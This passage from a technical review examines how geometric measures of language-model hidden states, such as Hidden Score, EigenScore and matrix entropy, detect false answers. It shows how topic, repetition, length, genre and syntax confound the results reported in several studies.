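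| Surprise | Above 0.5 if the false statements are still harder to predict | About 0.5 |

Matching on next-token probability could remove a real signal, because these probabilities are themselves a measure of uncertainty. An AUROC of 0.5 after matching would show that the score adds nothing to the probabilities, but not that it fails to measure uncertainty. For someone choosing a detector, though, only the added value matters, because the probabilities take less computation to obtain.

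The spread score could carry much of the same information as token frequency and next-token probability. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple linear method could recover much of a text's average log-probability from its hidden states. Researchers could measure the overlap by predicting errors from token frequency and next-token probability, then checking whether adding the spread score improves the predictions on new examples.

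No published study of EigenScore, Hidden Score or D-Score appears to have matched true and false statements on both token frequency and next-token probability, although three studies come close.

Yeats and colleagues kept the wording fixed and changed only a number, as in "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438". A wrong number close to the right one is probably about as common in text, so the comparison roughly controls for token frequency. For the smallest errors, Hidden Score's AUROC was 0.88 on multiplication, 0.66 on historical dates and 0.51 on counting words. These figures come from the best layer for each task, which inflates them somewhat, but rare tokens are unlikely to explain an AUROC as high as 0.88.

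Surprise could still be the explanation, because a model that can multiply will give the correct product a higher probability than nearby numbers. But surprise should also have raised Hidden Score in the passages with inserted errors, where a measure based on output probabilities worked well and Hidden Score did no better than guessing. Perhaps a few surprising tokens noticeably affect the score of one short sentence but not that of a long passage.

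*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compares EigenScore and perplexity on the same questions. With Llama-3-8B, EigenScore had the higher AUROC on TriviaQA (0.744 against 0.727), while perplexity had the higher AUROC on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems (0.781 against 0.729). Averaged over all eight datasets, perplexity did about as well as EigenScore (0.660 against 0.653), even though it needs only one answer and no hidden states. The two measures might catch different errors, but the study did not test them in combination.

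Medina and colleagues did combine the two kinds of signal. Their detector, GLU, multiplies a token-level uncertainty score by a geometric factor:

$$\text{GLU} = (1+\tilde S)\,\bar R$$

Here $\bar R$ is the average uncertainty of the least certain tokens, and $\tilde S$ is the collision entropy of the response's token vectors, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Across 18 combinations of models and datasets, GLU had an average AUROC of 0.676, compared with 0.655 for the average log-probability of the response, and it scored higher in 12 of the 18. The researchers conclude that the geometry detects confident errors that token-level scores do not.

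Any of three other differences between $\bar R$ and the average log-probability could account for the gain of 0.021, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the geometry. $\bar R$ uses entropy instead of the probability of the chosen token, adds a measure of how much evidence the model has for its top candidates, and counts only the least certain tokens.

One version of GLU in the same study applies the geometric factor to the token-level formula of LogTokU, an existing detector. Adding the factor did not change the average AUROC, which was 0.574 for both methods.

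The formula also limits how much the geometry can help detect confident errors, since the factor can at most double the token-level score. If a confident error has a token-level uncertainty of 0.1, its GLU score can't exceed 0.2, however widely its vectors spread, so it will always rank as less uncertain than a response with a token-level uncertainty of 0.25.

The researchers also tried adding the two signals instead of multiplying them, and the average AUROC fell to 0.621. They take this as evidence for multiplication. But in their convention, greater uncertainty corresponds to a more negative token-level score and a larger $\tilde S$. Adding them as printed therefore makes a response with widely spread vectors look more certain, so the poor result may come from the wrong sign.

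The paper's best evidence that geometry adds information beyond token entropy is a plot of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to TriviaQA questions. Among answers with below-median token entropy, the wrong ones still tend to have more widely spread vectors. But entropy still varies within this group, and the wrong answers may be concentrated near the top of its range. Comparing answers within narrower entropy bands would reduce this problem, and computing the AUROC of $\bar R$ with and without the geometric factor would measure how much the geometry contributes.

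## Topic, syntax and the form of the answer

Two texts can be equally easy to predict and still differ in topic, length and sentence structure, all of which can affect how widely their token vectors spread. Yeats and colleagues examined these effects by changing one feature of a response at a time. They computed Hidden Score and matrix entropy on the same responses, and the two measures often gave conflicting results.

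### Responses built from a template

The researchers wrote 550 questions with numerical answers. Of these, 400 ask for the product of two whole numbers from 40 to 59, 70 ask for the year of a famous event, and 80 ask how many times a word appears in a list. Each response quotes the question before answering it, as in the earlier 46 × 53 example. The researchers ran each prompt and response through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded the hidden states of all the tokens.

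They then changed the correct responses in five ways, each with three levels of severity:

- To make a response false, they added a number to the answer or subtracted one from it. The largest errors were 100 to 999 in multiplication, 21 to 50 years in history and 3 in counting.
- To make it less confident, they put "probably", "maybe" or "not" before the answer.
- To make it irrelevant, they kept the response but changed the question in the prompt.
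- To make it incoherent, they repeated the response until there were two, three or four copies, all with wrong answers except the last.
- To make it incomplete, they cut it off after 90%, 80% or 70% of its length and added the marker that ends a text.

Free-form answers vary much more than these templates do, and only one model read them, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

### Differences between topics

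The table shows the AUROCs for the largest factual errors, with the Attention Score for comparison. The last row is a calculation explained below.

| Questions | Hidden Score | Matrix entropy | Attention Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| History | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Counting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| All three together | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Expected if topics don't overlap | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

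Hidden Score detects incorrect multiplication results well, but it is close to chance on counting. The size of the error makes little difference. Making the multiplication errors about a hundred times larger raised the AUROC only from 0.88 to 0.92.

Each figure again comes from the best of the 32 layers. For Hidden Score, that was layer 30 for multiplication, layer 16 for history and layer 14 for counting. A detector that had to use the same layer for every topic would probably do worse on at least one of them.

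The AUROC for all three topics together is low because typical scores differ between topics. Suppose a true and a false multiplication text score −2 and −1, and a true and a false counting text score 3 and 4. Within each topic, the false text scores higher, so the AUROC is 1. When we combine the topics, we also compare the false multiplication text with the true counting text, which scores higher, so the AUROC falls to 0.75.

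More generally, suppose the scores of different topics don't overlap at all. When we compare a false text from one topic with a true text from another, the topics alone determine which scores higher. If each topic has as many false texts as true ones, the false text wins exactly half of these comparisons. Let $w$ be the share of comparisons in which both texts come from the same topic, and let $\bar A$ be the average AUROC for those comparisons. The overall AUROC is then

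$$A = w\bar A + \frac{1-w}{2}$$

The combined set has 75 multiplication questions, 70 history questions and 80 counting questions, so $w$ is about one third. Even a score that was perfect within every topic would reach only 0.67 overall. For Hidden Score, $\bar A$ is 0.71, which gives 0.57 overall, the same as the measured value. Some of this agreement may be luck, since the figures for separate topics come from different layers. Still, the calculation suggests that differences between topics can explain nearly all of the drop.

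The spread of hidden states can track uncertainty within each topic even when its AUROC on a mixed dataset is low. Confounding, for example by how rare a subject is, can also make the spread seem to track uncertainty when it doesn't.

### Repetition and contradiction

The next table shows the AUROCs for the most severe version of each of the other changes, with all three topics together.

| Change | Hidden Score | Matrix entropy |
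|---|---|---|
| "Not" before the answer | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Prompt about a different topic | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Four copies with contradictory answers | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Response cut off after 70% | 0.83 | 0.39 |

A response that gives four different answers to one question looks more uncertain than any of the others. Matrix entropy is higher for almost all of these responses than for the correct ones, but Hidden Score is lower. A detector that flagged high Hidden Scores would rank the contradictory responses as the most trustworthy. Using a different layer wouldn't help, because the best result from any layer is 0.03.

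Hidden Score falls because the copies contain nearly the same token vectors. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found that in the early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B, the nearest neighbours of a word's vector are almost all vectors of the same word in other contexts. A vector that nearly repeats an earlier one lies very close to the span of the earlier vectors, so it adds a large negative logarithm to the score.

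A text with two tokens whose vectors have length 1 and are at a right angle has eigenvalues of 1 and 1, a Hidden Score of 0 and a matrix entropy of 0.69. Suppose the text is then repeated, and each new vector has a cosine of 0.99 with its original and is perpendicular to both vectors of the other token. The eigenvalues become 1.99, 1.99, 0.01 and 0.01. Hidden Score falls to −1.96 while matrix entropy rises slightly to 0.72, whether or not the repeated text contradicts itself.

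The rise in matrix entropy probably has more to do with the length of the text. The first token of a text often has an extremely long vector, which dominates the eigenvalues when the text is short. Suppose one vector has a squared length of 100 and ten others have a length of 1, all of them perpendicular. The matrix entropy is 0.51. If the ten short vectors appear four times each, the long vector's share of the total falls from 91% to 71%, and the matrix entropy rises to 1.26 even though there are no new directions.

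Skean and colleagues tested repetition and length separately. They replaced some tokens in Wikipedia passages with other tokens from the same passage, which made the text more repetitive without changing its length. In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, matrix entropy fell sharply with this repetition and rose when they used longer passages instead. Repeating a whole response makes the text both more repetitive and longer, and in the templates, length seems to have the stronger effect.

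A simple control would be to repeat the correct answer four times. If matrix entropy rose just as much, it would be detecting the extra text rather than the contradiction. Yeats and colleagues don't report this test, so the AUROC of 1.00 is weak evidence that matrix entropy detects incoherence.

Repetition may also explain why Hidden Score detects irrelevant responses so well. A relevant response quotes the question in the prompt, so many of its tokens are near-copies of tokens in the prompt. If the prompt asks something else, the quoted question is new text and adds more volume. Hidden Score worked best on these responses in the first layer, before the model had done much processing, which suggests the score reflected the overlap in wording.

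Length could similarly explain the results for incomplete responses. Hidden Score still depends on length after dividing by the number of tokens, because each new vector has more earlier vectors to overlap with and so tends to add less to the total. Cutting off the end therefore tends to raise the average. Matrix entropy, which isn't divided by the number of tokens, was lower for nearly every incomplete multiplication response than for the complete ones.

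The result for "not" is weak evidence about confidence, because putting "not" before a correct answer produces a confident denial of a true statement, while "probably" and "maybe" express doubt. Yeats and colleagues conclude that the scores aren't strongly correlated with stated confidence.

### Comparing an answer with altered versions of itself

To remove the differences between topics, Yeats and colleagues compare each response with copies that have a different answer. They change the number by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5, and compute the score $f$ for the original and for each altered copy. If $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the six altered scores, the normalised score is

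$$f^* = \frac{f-\mu}{s}$$

For example, suppose the correct response scores 2.0 and its altered copies score 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.5. The copies have a mean of 2.3 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so the response's normalised score is −2.3. If a different topic raised all seven scores by 10, the normalised score would be the same. A false answer should score about the same as most of its altered copies, so its normalised score should be closer to zero.

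For the smallest errors in the combined set, this raised Hidden Score's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96. Matrix entropy also reached 0.96, and the Attention Score reached 0.89.

Removing the differences between topics can't explain the whole improvement. Before normalisation, Hidden Score's AUROC for these errors was 0.51 within counting, and comparisons between two counting texts make up 13% of the total. Even if the normalised score ranked every other pair correctly, it would need an AUROC of about 0.68 within counting to reach 0.96 overall. Normalisation must therefore also remove differences between questions on the same topic, such as the length of the list of words.

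This test compares a text with other versions of itself, which the test using passages with inserted errors did not do. The result is strong evidence that, in these templates, the correct number usually gives a smaller volume than nearby wrong numbers. It is also a reason to doubt that the raw score measures uncertainty, because the spread is nearly useless for comparing different questions and is informative only when we know the spread for other answers to the same question.

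As with the raw score, the effect could still come from surprise, and someone could normalise the answer's probability in the same way. Yeats and colleagues don't compare their method with this alternative. Confident errors would probably remain a problem too. If a model has learned the wrong year for an event, the response with that year may well have the smallest volume.

The test also suits the method unusually well. Every false answer in the counting questions was wrong by exactly 1, so one of its six altered copies always contained the correct answer. In real use, the correct answer often won't be among the alternatives.

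Applying the method to ordinary text would take more work. Someone has to find the words that contain the answer, which the researchers suggest another language model could do, and then choose alternatives. Choosing them is easy for a year but harder for a person's name, because a rarer name could change the spread by itself. For each claim, the model also has to read six altered copies of the text as well as the original, so a biography with 20 claims would need 120 altered copies.

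### Surface complexity and meaning

Research on syntax and genre often measures intrinsic dimension. Vectors can have a low intrinsic dimension and still spread in many directions, like the twisting curve described earlier. Hidden Score, matrix entropy and effective rank depend on eigenvalues, so they respond to this linear spread.

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, measured both. They generated 17-word sentences from a fixed pattern with 12 slots, each with 50 possible words. In the most varied dataset, they chose all 12 words independently. In the others, they tied neighbouring words together in groups of two, three or four, which left six, four or three independent choices. They also made a shuffled version of each dataset, with the words of each sentence in random order.

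The measurements used the last token's vector from each of 10,000 sentences per dataset. Intrinsic dimension was estimated from the distances between each vector and its two nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller averages $1/d$, so an average of 0.1 indicates a dimension of 10. Linear dimension was the number of principal directions needed to account for 99% of the variance. Intrinsic dimension was in the tens, while linear dimension was in the thousands for the larger models.

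Intrinsic dimension and linear dimension were both higher when the sentences had more independent choices. But shuffling the words lowered the intrinsic dimension and raised the linear dimension. The researchers conclude that intrinsic dimension reflects meaningful structure, while linear dimension reflects the surface complexity of the text.

To test this, they compressed each dataset with gzip, which produces larger files when the text has fewer repeated patterns. In the six largest models, the rank correlation between file size and linear dimension was between 0.86 and 1.0. None of the correlations with intrinsic dimension was significant. Each correlation uses only eight datasets, but the pattern is consistent across the larger models. The link with linear dimension also appeared at the start of training, before the models had learned any facts to be uncertain about.

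This suggests that varied wording could raise a score based on eigenvalues even if the variation has nothing to do with the model's knowledge. The evidence is indirect for Hidden Score because Lee and colleagues compared vectors from different sentences. The distinction matters because intrinsic dimension rose instead of falling when Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled the tokens within a text and compared the vectors of that text.

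### Nested clauses and ambiguous sentences

Sentence structure can affect the geometry even when the words hardly change. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares sentences such as "The blacksmith is babbling and the politicians are doubting" with versions that replace "and" with "that", which places the second clause inside the first. It tests six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, again comparing the last-token vectors of many sentences.

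In all six models, the nested sentences had a higher intrinsic dimension from around the middle layers onwards. The researchers also moved a relative clause from the end of a sentence to the middle, as in "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting". This raised the dimension only in earlier layers. In four of the six models, the simpler sentences, with the clause at the end, had the higher dimension in later layers.

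A third comparison, between ambiguous and unambiguous sentences, is more closely related to uncertainty. In "The friend of the mother who gave birth got cold", either the friend or the mother could have given birth. Replacing "friend" with "boy" removes the ambiguity. The ambiguous sentences generally had a slightly higher dimension, perhaps because the models represent both readings. Nesting had a clearer effect, although it doesn't add uncertainty.

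Predictability could explain some of these results, because the more complex sentences were, on average, less predictable for every model. The experiment also measured intrinsic dimension rather than volume, so although it shows that grammar affects the geometry of hidden states, it doesn't show how much grammar changes Hidden Score.

### Genre and reading level

*Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) studies the token vectors within single texts, as Hidden Score does. The texts have at least 150 tokens, and the vectors come from three models. The table shows the average intrinsic dimension by genre for one of these models, Gemma-2-2B.

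| Genre | Average intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|
| Scientific and technical writing | 7.5–8 |
| News and encyclopedia articles | 8–9 |
| Opinion, forum posts and fiction | 9–10.5 |

The order of the genres was nearly the same for the other two models. A detector that treated a high intrinsic dimension as a sign of error would tend to rate an accurate personal essay as more likely to contain errors than a false scientific abstract.

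Word choice seems to explain much of the difference. With Gemma, intrinsic dimension had a correlation of 0.47 with the variety of words in a text and −0.40 with the overlap in content words between neighbouring sentences. Scientific writing repeats its technical terms, while fiction uses a wider vocabulary. Syntactic variety had a correlation of only −0.10 in human-written texts. This doesn't contradict the results for nested clauses, which came from carefully matched sentences.

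The researchers also measured 189 texts, each in an elementary, an intermediate and an advanced version. The average dimension was 9.5 for the elementary versions and 12.5 for the advanced ones. That gap is as large as the whole range of genre averages in the table, even though the versions cover the same material. This supports the warning in *D-Score* that complex text can score highly without containing an error.

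Pedashenko and colleagues found very low values when a model repeated itself and very high values when it produced disconnected fragments, while most well-formed texts fell between 5 and 15. A detector for these failures would need to flag both unusually low and unusually high values.

They also disagree with Viswanathan and colleagues about uncertainty. After adjusting for text length, they found almost no correlation between intrinsic dimension and the entropy of the model's predictions. Length alone can't explain the disagreement, because Viswanathan and colleagues used 1,024 tokens from every text. The studies used different models and estimators, and either difference might explain it.

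One of their arguments applies to linear spread as well. Reversing the sign of every hidden state leaves all the distances and inner products between vectors unchanged, so Hidden Score, matrix entropy and effective rank stay the same. But it can turn a nearly even set of next-token probabilities into one that strongly favours a single token. The geometry of a set of vectors therefore can't determine the entropy of the predictions by itself. Any connection has to come from what the model learned in training.

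Hidden Score, which is based on volume, could rank the genres differently from intrinsic dimension. The genre differences in intrinsic dimension also don't show how much Hidden Score varies. Pedashenko and colleagues found only weak correlations overall between intrinsic dimension and measures of how evenly the vectors fill the space. They estimate that the tokens of a typical text extend in about 60 linear directions but have an intrinsic dimension of only about 10.

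### When vocabulary creates a false difference

Even a large difference in intrinsic dimension may come from how researchers choose the texts. Osman and colleagues compared nouns with prepositions, using 10,000 vectors for each and estimating the dimension from each vector's 128 nearest neighbours. Nouns had a much higher dimension in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B. But the noun vectors came from more than 2,600 different words, and the preposition vectors from only about 43. When they used 25 different words from each class, matched for frequency, prepositions had the higher dimension.

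The reversal happened because the original comparison measured different things for prepositions and nouns. Each preposition appeared about 230 times on average, so all 128 neighbours of a preposition's vector could be the same word in other contexts. Each noun appeared only about four times, so most of its neighbours had to be other nouns. The estimate for prepositions therefore described how one word varies with context, while the estimate for nouns described how different words are arranged.

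In general, the change begins when the number of neighbours equals the number of examples per word. With 10,000 vectors and 128 neighbours, it begins at about 78 different words. Osman and colleagues confirmed the rule in eight models. Schulte (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argues more broadly that common estimators don't track the true intrinsic dimension of hidden states.

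Hidden Score doesn't use nearest neighbours, so this rule doesn't apply to it directly. But its response to repeated text shows it also depends on how often words recur. A comparison between true and false texts therefore needs to match them for length and repetition as well as topic.
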